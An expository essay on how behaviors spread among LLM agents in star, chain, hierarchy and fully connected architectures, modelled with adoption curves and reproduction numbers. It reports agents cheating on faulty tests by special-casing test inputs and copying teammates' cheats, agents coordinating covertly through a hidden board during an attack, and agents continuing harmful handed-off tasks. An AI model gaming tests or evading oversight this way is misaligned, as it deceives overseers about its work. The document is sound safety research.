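# How Multi-Agent Architectures Contain or Accelerate Behavioral Contagion

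## Behavioral contagion and the four architectures

Behavioral contagion is the spread of a behavior, belief or goal from one member of a group to another through exposure. Gustave Le Bon used the term in 1895 to describe how crowds behave, and social scientists later applied it to health habits, riots and solar panel purchases. Researchers now study the same process in groups of AI agents that read one another's work. If one coding agent cheats to pass a faulty test, and a second agent reads that code and cheats because of it, the cheating has spread by contagion. How far it spreads depends partly on the agents and partly on the system's architecture, meaning which agents read which others' work.

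### Agents and the channels between them

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by four parts: the model, the tools it can call (such as web search or code execution), a memory, and a decision function that maps the agent's history to its next action. At each step the agent acts, observes the result and adds both to its history, which the model reads before the next step. A multi-agent system has two or more such agents and some way for them to communicate.

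Contagion spreads through an agent's history, which can include text that another agent wrote. The simplest route is a direct message. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, every member of an agent team in Claude Code, a coding tool, has a mailbox file, and the software delivers new messages automatically. Each agent has its own context window, the text its model can read at one time, so it can't see another agent's work until a message or something else adds that work to its window.

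A shared file can also carry behavior between agents, without being addressed to any of them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave teams of coding agents a record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, which any agent could open before submitting its own. The third route is a memory note, which an agent writes for its own later use or for a successor. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave a team of six coding agents all three routes through a private messaging tool, shared working files, and a MEMORY.md file for notes meant to survive a wipe of the agent's context.

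None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Vaid used only released models with fixed weights, and every agent's instructions forbade the cheat. Agents pass only text to one another, and a fresh copy of the model with an empty history and no access to the files starts without that text.

### The architectures as graphs

A graph can describe the pattern of communication exactly. Each agent is a node, and a directed link from A to B means that B receives A's output. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hiring system with three agents. A resume screener sends its assessment to an HR assistant and a hiring manager, and those two send their responses to each other, which makes four directed links. An agent's degree is the number of agents it communicates with directly, so all three agents have degree two. However, the screener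 can pass a bias to the other two but cannot pick one up from them, because it doesn't receive their output.

Four architectures recur in practice:

- **Hub-and-spoke (star).** One central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which do not talk to each other. A coding team often works this way: the main agent hands out tasks and its subagents return their results to it. In Claude Code the main agent can also name its subagents, and named ones can message each other, which adds links between the spokes.
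- **Chain.** Each agent receives the work of the one before it and passes its own to the next. In a document pipeline, one agent might extract the terms of a contract, the next summarize them, and a third translate the summary.
- **Fully connected.** Every agent sees every other agent's messages, as on a debate panel. Anthropic suggests such a panel for a stubborn software bug: five teammates take rival theories and try to disprove one another's.
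- **Hierarchy.** Agents sit in layers, each reporting to one above and directing several below, like a manager with sub-teams. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes one at Cursor, which makes coding software. Planners create tasks and can start sub-planners for particular areas, while workers complete the tasks without coordinating with other workers.

Seven agents are enough to show how different these graphs are. The hierarchy in the table has one manager, two sub-leads and four workers, who send messages both up and down.

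| Architecture | Directed links | Degree | Longest route for a trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub-and-spoke | 12 | 6 at the center, 1 at the edge | 2 steps |
| Chain | 6 | 2 inside, 1 at the ends | 6 steps, forward only |
| Fully connected | 42 | 6 for every agent | 1 step |
| Hierarchy | 12 | manager 2, sub-lead 3, worker 1 | 4 steps |

A chain of *n* agents has *n* − 1 directed links, a star or a hierarchy has 2(*n* − 1), and a fully connected system has *n*(*n* − 1). With twenty agents, the counts are 19, 38 and 380.

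Studies use different names for these architectures. Kim and colleagues call the star "centralized", peer-to-peer exchange "decentralized", and a hierarchy in which agents at the same level also communicate "hybrid". They add an "independent" type, in which agents never read each other's output and the system only pools their results. Papadopoulos and colleagues use "fully connected" to mean that the first agent to carry the idea can reach all the others. Comparing the actual links between agents is safer than relying on these names.

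An organization chart can also leave links out. The workers in Lin's hierarchy do not coordinate, but hundreds of them push code to the same branch of one project, so a worker can come across another's code without either sending a message. What matters for contagion is who can read whose output, and those links form a much denser network than the tree on the chart.

### Counting what spreads

The trait is the behavior, belief or goal whose spread a study follows. In Vaid's experiments, it is cheating on a programming test. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied ideologies, ranging from concern for whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. A seed is an agent that has the trait at the start. Papadopoulos and colleagues created one by writing the ideology and the drive to spread it into one agent's standing instructions. Chataigner and colleagues replaced an agent's response with a biased one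 written in advance, which let them control what entered the network. A seed can also arise by itself, as when an agent finds a way to cheat without being prompted.

An exposure occurs each time an agent sees the trait in another agent's message, work or file. Adoption occurs when the agent takes up the trait, and each study needs a criterion for it. Vaid counted a submission if it passed the faulty test by forbidden means, and had language models confirm the cases without knowing the experimental condition. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model score each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3, and counted only a 3, which required the file to advocate the ideology clearly. This strict rule can miss agents that adopt the ideology. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, was recorded as not adopting an "AI welfare" ideology because it did not write to its memory file, apparently for lack of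 skill.

Studies of contagion report several outcomes that are easy to confuse, including reach (the share of agents that adopt a behavior) and speed. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbors, 11% cheated in the first round after a planted cheat and 30% three rounds later. An experiment that stopped after one round would have made the cheat look about a third as contagious. Two architectures can end with the same reach but give a supervisor very different amounts of time to notice the spread.

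The system's final output also depends on how it combines the agents' responses. On a panel of five that decides by majority vote, a behavior reaches the output only if at least three agents adopt it. In a chain, the last agent's work is the output, so the behavior reaches it only if that agent adopts it, regardless of how many agents upstream do. Chataigner and colleagues compared individual and majority decisions in a mesh, a network in which each of five agents hears from three others. After they planted biased responses in four of the five, 10% of later individual decisions by the model Qwen3-8B differed from those in an undisturbed run, but only 5% of the majority decisions did. A study of a voting system will therefore underestimate the spread if it checks only the final answer, and overestimate the damage if it counts only adopters.

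### Contagion and independent convergence

Agents built on the same model often do the same thing without any contact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of which gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". According to Anthropic, only the context, the surrounding software and the underlying model distinguish one agent from another, so agents act alike when these are alike. Someone who found the 18 branches afterwards could easily think the agents had copied the name from one another.

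In a more serious case from Vaid's data, 133 of 408 agents (33%) in teams whose members could read each other's submissions cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nobody to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* distinguishes between agent-to-agent spread and environment-to-agent spread, in which a feature of a shared codebase or website sets off many agents at once. Both produce many misbehaving agents, but changing which agents can read each other's work affects only agent-to-agent spread.

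Exposure to a behavior can also coincide with an existing inclination toward it. Anderson discusses a group of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation and coordinated through a hidden message board. At least one agent concluded in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) that it should continue because its peers were doing it. This looks like contagion, but the agents exposed to the behavior were also the ones most disposed to it, since an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

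Distinguishing contagion from coincidence requires a matched run without the seed, using the same model, task, architecture and random settings. Contagion is measured as the adoption rate with the seed minus the rate without it. Chataigner and colleagues ran every configuration five times with the seed and five times without it. They also compared the unseeded runs with one another, since a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. This natural variation was substantial for three of their six model setups, and only divergence above it counts as an effect of the seed. As a further check, they planted random responses in place of biased ones. Qwen3-8B then changed many decisions but moved little toward the bias, so a planted message can disrupt an agent's decisions without passing on any behavior.

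Subtracting the rate in the comparison condition can shrink a result considerably. Vaid had some agents work where they could see a cheat that had been accepted, then write notes for a fresh agent, which had only those notes to go by on a new problem. Of the fresh agents, 39% cheated, compared with 32% in the comparison condition, so only the difference of 7 percentage points suggests transmission through the notes.

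His large networks are harder to interpret in this respect. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated at a rate of 44%, and the rest at 2%, but all 12 networks contained a planted cheater, so the comparison is between agents inside seeded networks. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from 0% to 14%, even though the agents saw no cheating they could copy. But agents in the 2% group also had honest neighbors whose code failed, so copying is still the much more likely explanation for most of the gap.

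### One exposure or several

Two competing accounts of adoption come from the study of human networks. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy contrasted them in 2007.

In simple contagion, a single exposure can be enough for an agent to adopt a trait, and each further exposure is another independent chance of adoption. The trait can therefore spread along any link, including the only link between two groups.

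According to the theory of complex contagion, an agent is unlikely to adopt a trait until several of its peers show it. The trait therefore needs places where an agent can meet several adopters, and it tends not to spread between groups joined by a single link.

The same network structure can thus help one kind of contagion spread and hinder the other. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) argues that long ties, which join distant parts of a network, shorten the route for a simple contagion but may hold back a complex one if too few independent paths run alongside them. According to *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025), the standard measures of distance and centrality, which researchers developed for simple contagion, tend to predict complex contagion poorly.

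The ranking of these architectures can reverse depending on how much exposure an agent needs before it adopts a trait. With seven agents and one seed, if a single exposure always suffices, the fully connected system is the worst, because all six other agents adopt in the first round, while a chain needs six steps to carry the trait from its first agent to its last. If an agent instead adopts only when more than half of the peers it reads show the trait, nobody adopts in the fully connected system, because the seed is only one of the six peers each agent reads. In the chain, each agent reads only its predecessor, so a seed at the head still converts everyone.

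But "several peers" can mean either a count or a share. If an agent needs two adopters among its peers, whatever their share, the chain becomes the safest architecture because no agent in it reads two peers, while two seeds are enough to take over the fully connected system. A simulation can choose between a count and a share in a detail that is easy to miss. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) converts the share of an agent's neighbors that hold a belief into a number out of ten before asking the model whether it adopts the belief. Under that rule, an agent whose only neighbor is a believer would read that ten of its ten peers agree.

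Experiments with language-model agents have so far given mixed results on whether contagion spreads further in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbors are often neighbors of one another, or in random ones. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that a belief about the next day's temperature spread further in clustered networks, as complex contagion predicts. In Vaid's experiment, cheating spread somewhat further in random networks, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference.

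## How many adopting peers an agent needs to see

How far a behavior spreads through a network depends first on how a single agent responds to it. An adoption curve gives the probability that an agent adopts the behavior for each number of peers that show it. Researchers can measure this curve without building a network by showing copies of the same agent zero, one, two or more adopters and recording how often the copies adopt the behavior.

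### Two shapes of adoption curve

In simple contagion, each exposure gives an agent the same independent chance *b* of adopting. The agent resists all *k* exposures with probability (1 − *b*)ᵏ, so the adoption curve is 1 − (1 − *b*)ᵏ. If a share *a* of agents would show the trait without any exposure, the curve becomes 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)ᵏ.

In complex contagion, an agent's probability of adopting a behavior follows an S-shaped curve. It stays low for the first few adopting peers, rises steeply around a threshold, and then levels off. Researchers usually place the threshold where the probability reaches 50%. The table compares a simple contagion curve with *b* = 0.3 and an S-shaped curve with a threshold of three peers.

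| Adopting peers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | 0% | 30% | 51% | 66% | 76% | 83% |
| S-shape | 0% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

In simple contagion, the first exposure adds the most to an agent's probability of adopting and each later one adds less, while on an S-shaped curve the second or third adopter adds more than the first. The 50% threshold alone can't distinguish the two patterns, because an agent in a simple contagion with *b* = 0.2 also needs about three exposures to reach it.

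### Claims that an agent cannot check

Banerjee and Moghaddas measured adoption curves for claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. Their prompt stated a claim, told the agent how many of its ten peers had accepted it, and said that the others had not weighed in. The agent had to answer ADOPT or DECLINE. They tested every number of accepting peers from zero to ten. Instead of sampling many answers, they calculated the probability of adoption from the model's scores for the first token of each answer.

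The curves were S-shaped, and the threshold depended heavily on how the prompt described the peers. For a plausible claim (22°C), the model Qwen2.5-3B needed three peers if they were described as professional meteorologists, and 9.4 (interpolated between nine and ten) if they were "people known for spreading rumors". Less plausible claims had higher thresholds. With peers of no stated expertise, Mistral-7B needed 2.1 peers for 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. Telling Qwen that Boston was in a record heat wave raised its threshold for 22°C, because the claim no longer fitted that context.

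If an agent follows Bayes' rule and treats each endorsement as a separate piece of evidence, its belief in a claim rises along an S-shaped curve. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the claim is true, and each endorsement multiplies the odds by five. The probability is then 5% after one endorsement, 20% after two, 56% after three and 86% after four. A less plausible claim starts from lower odds, and an unreliable source multiplies them by less, so in either case the agent needs more endorsements. The two models followed this pattern only roughly. With better sources, the measured curves mostly shifted sideways and kept much the same shape, whereas under Bayes' rule they should also have become steeper.

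The experiment is weakened by the agent's standard instructions, which already described a threshold. They presented the agent as a reasonable person called Morgan and added: "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too." An agent that follows this sentence will produce something like an S-shape. The results for other personas reflect their instructions even more directly. Qwen agents with a credulous persona adopted after a single peer, and "hardened" agents, which were told that peer opinion barely affected them, never adopted. These results show that a few words in the instructions can move an agent from one extreme to the other, but they provide little evidence of how many peers an agent would need to see without those words. Both models are also very small by 2026 standards, with about 3 and 7 billion parameters.

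Other experiments found S-shaped curves without such an instruction. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control versus gun rights to cats versus dogs. An agent saw a shuffled list of 49 other agents with the opinion each supported, and chose the one it wanted to support. For almost all models and pairs, the probability of choosing the first opinion fitted the formula

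*P* = ½ {tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

Here *m* is the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the other. The bias *h* measures the model's own preference for the first opinion, and *β* measures how strongly it follows the majority. The probability of choosing the first opinion crosses 50% where *m* = −*h*. A model with *h* = 0.2 would therefore be more likely to choose its preferred opinion until 60% of the others supported the opposite one. The curve kept its S-shape across five different wordings of the prompt.

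Those agents were not shown their previous opinions. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, reminded the agent of its previous yes-or-no answer and then told it what percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite. Again, the agent's chance of changing its answer followed an S-shaped curve as disagreement rose. Gemini 1.5 Flash usually changed its answer only when about 70% or more of its peers disagreed, compared with 40–50% for GPT-4o-mini. The threshold also depended on the direction of the change. On a question about feelings toward green energy, Gemini went from yes to no at 63% disagreement, but from no to yes only at 93%. Both models are now old, and the threshold varies too much between models and questions to apply a single figure to a new system.

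### A cheat in a teammate's code

Vaid studied something an agent can check for itself, using programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to write ABORT and explain why if they could not complete the task. An agent could pass all the tests only by breaking these rules, for example by returning the wrong answer whenever it recognized the test's input. Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna alone, 7% broke the rules to pass.

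In live teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison can't fully separate copying from the effect of the problem itself, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat may also lead the next to cheat. A later experiment avoided this by planting zero, one, two or three accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents at each number.

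These data allow a simple test of whether agents need reinforcement from several peers. With no cheat in view, gpt-4.1 agents cheated 9% of the time, so *a* is 0.09. With one in view, they cheated 86% of the time, so the honest share fell from 91% to 14%. One exposure therefore left 14/91, or about 15%, of otherwise honest agents unaffected, which makes *b* about 0.85. Three independent exposures should leave 0.91 × 0.154³, or 0.3%, of agents honest, for a cheating rate of 99.7%. If agents needed reinforcement, the observed rate would be higher than this prediction, because later exposures would have more effect than the first.

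| Model | No cheat | One cheat | Three cheats, predicted | Three cheats, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | almost 100% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 99.7% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 89% | 68% |

The observed rates for gpt-4.1 and terra were lower than predicted, whereas complex contagion requires them to be higher. For terra the gap is 21 percentage points, about three standard errors if the agents were independent. Luna's rate had almost no room to rise after one cheat, so its result fits either account. Luna's starting rate of 44% is also far above the 7% for lone agents, but it matches the rate for lone agents told that passing code counts as accepted.

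Each further copy of a cheat therefore added less than it would have if every exposure were an independent chance to adopt it. One explanation is that agents differ in how many cheats they need to see before they cheat. Terra's results would fit a group in which 17% cheat anyway, 41% need to see one cheat, 10% need two or three, and 32% need more or never cheat. All of these agents run the same model, so the differences would have to come from the problems and from chance in each run. Another explanation is that the exposures are not independent, because an agent that has already seen a working cheat and decided against using it gets little new reason to change its mind from a second version.

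Some models may not copy at all. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid did not test it with more than one accepted cheat per case.

### What the labels change

An accepted cheat gives an agent both code that passes the test and a sign that the system allows the cheat. Vaid separated the two by varying the labels in the record and the sentence explaining how acceptance works. The table combines results for luna from three of his experiments, so small differences between cells mean little.

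| | No sign of acceptance | Sign of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat in view | 4 of 68 (6%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Cheat in view | 54 of 84 (64%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

Seeing a working cheat and seeing a sign that cheating was accepted each had a large effect alone. If the two effects were independent, together they would produce about 79% cheating, but the observed rate was 96%. They therefore seem to strengthen each other, even though more copies of the same cheat add little.

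Removing only part of the sign of acceptance had less effect. Without the explanatory sentence, 68 of 84 agents copied the cheat, and without the labels, 74 did. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance and the teammate had been penalized reduced copying more, from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected. In a separate experiment, 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw.

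A note acknowledging that the visible test was faulty removed some of the excuse for copying but left the method in view. Cheating fell from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1 and from 61% to 32% for terra, but only from 95% to 81% for luna. The models evidently differ in how much their copying depends on seeing the method and how much on having an excuse.

Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, though such reasoning can leave out the real causes of a decision. Vaid also trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activations, to recognize when Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap, so the probe provides only weak evidence that the labels caused the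 difference. The scores suggest that even an unlabeled cheat registers partly as permission.

Whether agents copy a cheat also depends on the form it takes. An anonymous snippet of working cheat code raised cheating among lone luna agents only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and crediting it to an accepted teammate made no difference. In another experiment, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that a real agent had written, compared with 11 of 84 for one written by the experimenters. The chance *b* therefore depends on the cheat as well as the model, and experiments that seed an artificial cheat may underestimate how readily a natural one would spread.

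### Why claims and cheats give different curves

The disagreement most likely comes from what the agent learns from each additional peer. An agent can't look up tomorrow's temperature, so the only evidence in the prompt is how many peers believe the claim and how reliable they are. Each endorsement adds to that evidence, and the agent needs several before it accepts an unlikely claim.

A teammate's code is different, because one example is enough to show how to pass the test. The agent can adapt the code, run the visible tests and see the result, so a second example mostly repeats the first. Vaid's results with messages from cheaters fit this explanation. When the cheater also endorsed its approach in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. However, the endorsement came from the same teammate, so this result does not show how agents would respond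 to approval from someone else.

Model size alone does not explain the difference, because seeing an accepted cheat also raised cheating in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which are close in size to the models Banerjee and Moghaddas used. The instructions may explain part of it, since Morgan was told to wait for "enough" peers and Vaid's agents were told never to cheat.

Social information can also have most of its effect at the first mention. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) compared how strongly eight models conformed to a norm when its backing ranged from a casual mention by a few people to an order from an executive. Average conformity stayed between 80% and 88% and did not rise steadily with authority. An agent can follow a norm because others expect it to, without believing anything new. This could explain why a norm needs less support than a doubtful factual claim. The weakest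 backing tested already involved a few people, so the experiment does not show what effect a single peer would have.

The cleanest test would present the same cheat to one model in two ways. In the first version, the agent would read a teammate's code. In the second, it would read only how many teammates had passed by breaking the rule, not how they did it. If the explanation is right, the largest increase in cheating should come after one teammate in the first version and after several in the second.

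### Language models compared with people

Language models appear to have lower adoption thresholds than people, at least in one pair of closely matched experiments. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) gave five models two surveys that people had already taken. Participants chose among policies for capturing carbon dioxide from power plants in one survey and among new messaging apps in the other. Each option came with the percentage of the participant's friends who already supported or used it, and participants could always choose none. The models answered in the role of real participants, using details such as their age, education and income.

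The threshold follows from a comparison of utilities, which are numerical measures of how much someone values each option. Let *U*₀ be the value of keeping things as they are, *U*ₐ the value of the new option apart from its popularity, and *γ* the value added by going from no friends to all friends adopting. The person adopts once the share of adopting friends reaches

*τ* = (*U*₀ − *U*ₐ) / *γ*.

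If the status quo is ahead by 1, half of the person's friends must adopt first when *γ* is 2, but only a quarter when *γ* is 4.

All five models had lower average thresholds than the people in both surveys. Human thresholds clustered at the two extremes, with many people willing to adopt before any of their friends did and many unwilling even if all their friends did. The models' thresholds were mostly near zero. Popularity accounted for 13% of the total importance of attributes in people's policy choices, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5 and 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It accounted for only 12% for GPT-5 mini, but that model's threshold was still lower than the human one. Feng and colleagues rechecked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 by changing the prompt in four ways, and the result held for both.

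According to the formula, a low threshold can result from either stronger peer influence or weaker attachment to the status quo. A person who switches messaging apps has to learn the new one and persuade friends to follow, while a model playing that person doesn't have to do either. The method also assumes that each additional percentage point of friends who have adopted adds the same value, so it can estimate the threshold but not whether the first friend matters more than the third.

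A larger, newer comparison found a similar pattern for most models. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend songs based on their lyrics while seeing how many earlier agents had recommended each one. They measured how much these counts shifted the recommendations compared with those of agents that saw no counts. Averaged over 13 models, the shift was about nine times as large as in an earlier experiment with people, or four times when the list also put popular songs first. With the ranked list, GPT-5 came close to the human level. The ratios are only rough because the human experiment used different songs, which people listened to and downloaded.

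More capable models were not consistently better at resisting their peers. They herded less in the song experiment, but De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to follow the majority more closely than smaller ones from the same family. In De Marzo and colleagues' opinion tests, the models did little or no reasoning before answering, whereas the models that herded least in the song experiment were mostly reasoning models. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* found no significant relation between capability and conformity.

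### Number or share

The adoption curves so far don't show whether agents respond to the number of adopters or to their share of the group. Banerjee and Moghaddas always described ten peers, so three adopters were 30% of the group. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also used ten. Feng and colleagues defined the threshold as a share. Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats, but not in combination with team size.

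Only the experiments on opposing opinions varied group size widely. De Marzo and colleagues repeated their 2026 measurements for three models in groups of 20 to 500 agents. As groups grew, *β*, the pull of a given percentage lead, stayed about the same or rose slightly. If agents responded to the difference in numbers between the two camps, *β* would have been 25 times as large in a group of 500 as in one of 20. For this kind of choice, the share of peers holding an opinion therefore describes the agents' behavior much better than the number does.

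For older models, the influence of a given share of adopting peers also depended on the size of the group. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, asked agents to choose between two options with no reason to prefer either. For most models, the majority's influence (*β*) fell as the group grew, so a 60% majority had less effect in a large group than in a small one. The models had no comparable trouble with simple counting tasks, which suggests that they were not just losing track of a long list.

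Neither experiment shows how an agent responds to one cheat among several honest submissions. In one of Vaid's experiments, the record showed six teammates without labels, and one cheater among the six (17%) led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. Under the formula for opposing opinions, an agent would choose an option with that little support at least half the time only if its own bias toward the option, *h*, were at least 0.67. But Luna rarely cheats without encouragement, so majority-following poorly describes how it copies code.

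The result still fits both a threshold based on number, such as one cheater, and a threshold based on a low share, such as 10% of teammates. A record of thirty teammates with one cheater would distinguish the two, because that cheater would be only 3% of the group. However, an agent that doesn't read every entry might miss a single cheat in a long file, so the share could appear to matter even if one noticed cheat were always enough.

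What the peers that have not adopted the behavior do may matter as much as how many there are. In the weather experiment they had no stated view, and in the opinion experiments they supported the opposite side. In a coding team they may have submitted honest code that failed, and seeing that failure can encourage cheating. A 20% share of adopters can therefore describe very different situations. The experiments also presented all the adopters at once, so they do not show whether one teammate that cheats three times has the same effect as three teammates that each cheat once.

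Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s suggest one way to separate the effect of the number of adopting peers from the effect of their share of the group. Participants heard a group give an obviously wrong answer before they gave their own. When the group is unanimous, the share stays at 100% whatever the group's size, so any change in conformity with group size must come from the number. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which adapts the method to language models with seven unanimous peers, puts the human rate of conformity at about 32%.

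For behaviors that spread through shared work, three conditions would be enough to test whether the number or the share of adopting teammates matters: two adopters among four teammates, two among twenty, and ten among twenty. The first two should produce the same rate of adoption if only the number matters, and the first and third should if only the share matters.

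## Spread when one exposure can be enough

Whether a trait spreads through a team depends on how many other agents each adopter converts. Epidemiologists call the average while the trait is still rare the reproduction number, *R*. With *R* = 2, one seed leads on average to two adopters in the first generation, four in the second and eight in the third. With *R* = 0.5, the averages are a half, a quarter and an eighth, and the trait soon dies out.

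### From one link to the whole network

In a star, the central agent can convert many others and an agent at the edge only one, so a plain average per adopter describes the network badly. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, use a method from epidemiology that combines all the links into one number:

*R* = *q* × *τ* × *λ*.

Here *q* is the chance that one exposure makes an agent adopt, *τ* is the number of exposures each link carries while the sender is active, and *λ* is the largest eigenvalue of the link matrix. The formula can be built up in four steps.

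1. Start with one link. If an adopter sends a teammate three messages that show the trait (*τ* = 3) and each has a 10% chance of converting the teammate (*q* = 0.1), the strength of the link is *s* = *qτ* = 0.3. The exact chance of conversion is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, so the product slightly overstates it.
2. Write all the links as a table *A*, with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if agent *i* receives agent *j*'s output, and a 0 otherwise. This is the link matrix. An agent's chance of adopting in the next generation is about *s* times the sum of the chances that the agents it reads have just adopted. For the whole team, one generation therefore multiplies the list of chances by *sA*. The approximation works only while adopters are rare.
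3. After *t* generations, the multiplier is *s*ᵗ*A*ᵗ. The entries of *A*ᵗ count the routes of exactly *t* steps from one agent to another, including routes that double back.
4. If every agent can reach every other, the number of routes eventually grows by a constant average factor per step. That factor is *λ*, so adoptions multiply by *sλ* per generation.

The eigenvalue *λ* can be found by giving each agent a number, then replacing it with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. For some starting numbers, this multiplies every agent's number by the same factor, and *λ* is the largest such factor. In a fully connected team of 15, each agent reads 14 others, so if every agent starts with 1, every agent gets 14, and *λ* is 14. In a star of 15, if the center starts with √14 (about 3.74) and each edge agent with 1, the center gets 14 and each edge agent gets √14. Every number has grown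 by a factor of √14, so *λ* is about 3.74. With two-way links, *λ* lies between the average degree and the largest degree.

If *R* is below 1, each generation is expected to be smaller than the last. In a network of similar agents, the expected total, including the seed, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*), which gives five adopters at *R* = 0.8 and twenty at *R* = 0.95. If *R* is above 1, generations are expected to grow until agents without the trait start to run out.

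*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that hand unfinished work to one another. For similar agents, *R* is the number of handoffs an affected agent makes before someone stops it or it corrects itself, multiplied by the chance that the recipient continues the harmful work. In 20 test scenarios, four models did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases where they inherited a harmful task in progress and the instruction "Continue". If those percentages held for real handoffs, *R* would reach 1 when each affected agent made 2.5 handoffs at the 40% rate, or just over one at the 95% rate. Wu and colleagues did not measure the number of handoffs, and they warn against estimating *R* from a one-step test.

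*R* also doesn't depend on how often seeds arise. Even an agent that goes wrong by itself only once in 10,000 tasks has a 63% chance of producing at least one seed over 10,000 independent tasks. *R* then determines whether the seed remains an isolated failure.

The derivation holds only if a single exposure has some effect. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a mathematical study of how new words spread, covers the case in which the adoption curve starts out flat. A first exposure then has effectively zero strength, and in the paper's large-network equations, a vanishingly small share of adopters can't grow, however large the eigenvalue is.

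### Fifteen agents in four architectures

The table applies the formula to teams of 15 agents with two-way links. The hierarchy has four layers, with one, two, four and eight agents. The critical strength is 1/*λ*, the value of *s* at which *R* reaches 1.

| Architecture | Two-way links | Largest eigenvalue | Critical strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 14 | 2 cos(π/16) = 1.96 | 0.51 |
| Hierarchy | 14 | 2√2 cos(π/5) = 2.29 | 0.44 |
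| Star | 14 | √14 = 3.74 | 0.27 |
| Fully connected | 105 | 14 | 0.07 |

The chain, the hierarchy and the star have the same number of links, so the differences between them come only from how the links are arranged. Concentrating the links on one agent, as the star does, nearly halves the critical strength. With 100 agents, the critical strength is still 0.50 for a chain, but it falls to 0.10 for a star and 0.01 for a fully connected system.

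Vaid's experiments with planted cheats provide realistic estimates of how strongly one exposure influences an agent. One accepted cheat converted about 49% of the gpt-5.6-terra agents that would otherwise have stayed honest. At that rate, with one exposure per link, *R* would be 0.97 in the chain, 1.13 in the hierarchy, 1.85 in the star and 6.9 in the fully connected team. The rate for gpt-4.1 was about 85%, which would put *R* above 1 in all four. Nobody has tested the assumption behind the fully connected figures, which is that one cheat among 14 teammates' submissions is as persuasive as it was in Vaid's record.

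A chain whose agents only pass work forward has an eigenvalue of zero, because no route in it is longer than 14 steps. *R* is therefore zero too, but the chain isn't safe. If each handoff passes on the trait with probability 0.9, a seed at the head leads to 7.9 adopters on average. The eigenvalue describes growth that could continue indefinitely, so it doesn't capture how far a trait can travel down a chain without multiplying.

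Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, found another case where the eigenvalue is misleading. They had copies of Qwen2.5-7B update a small record of numbers and labels over 12 steps. Measures based on the eigenvalue ranked the one-way chain as the most stable architecture, but its total error was the largest, at 2,094, compared with 1,241 for a mesh and 1,184 for a star. Parks and Alharthi attribute this to small new errors each agent adds, which the star and the mesh partly average out. *R* measures how one trait spreads from its seed, so it can't account for errors that start at every step.

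### Percolation and final reach

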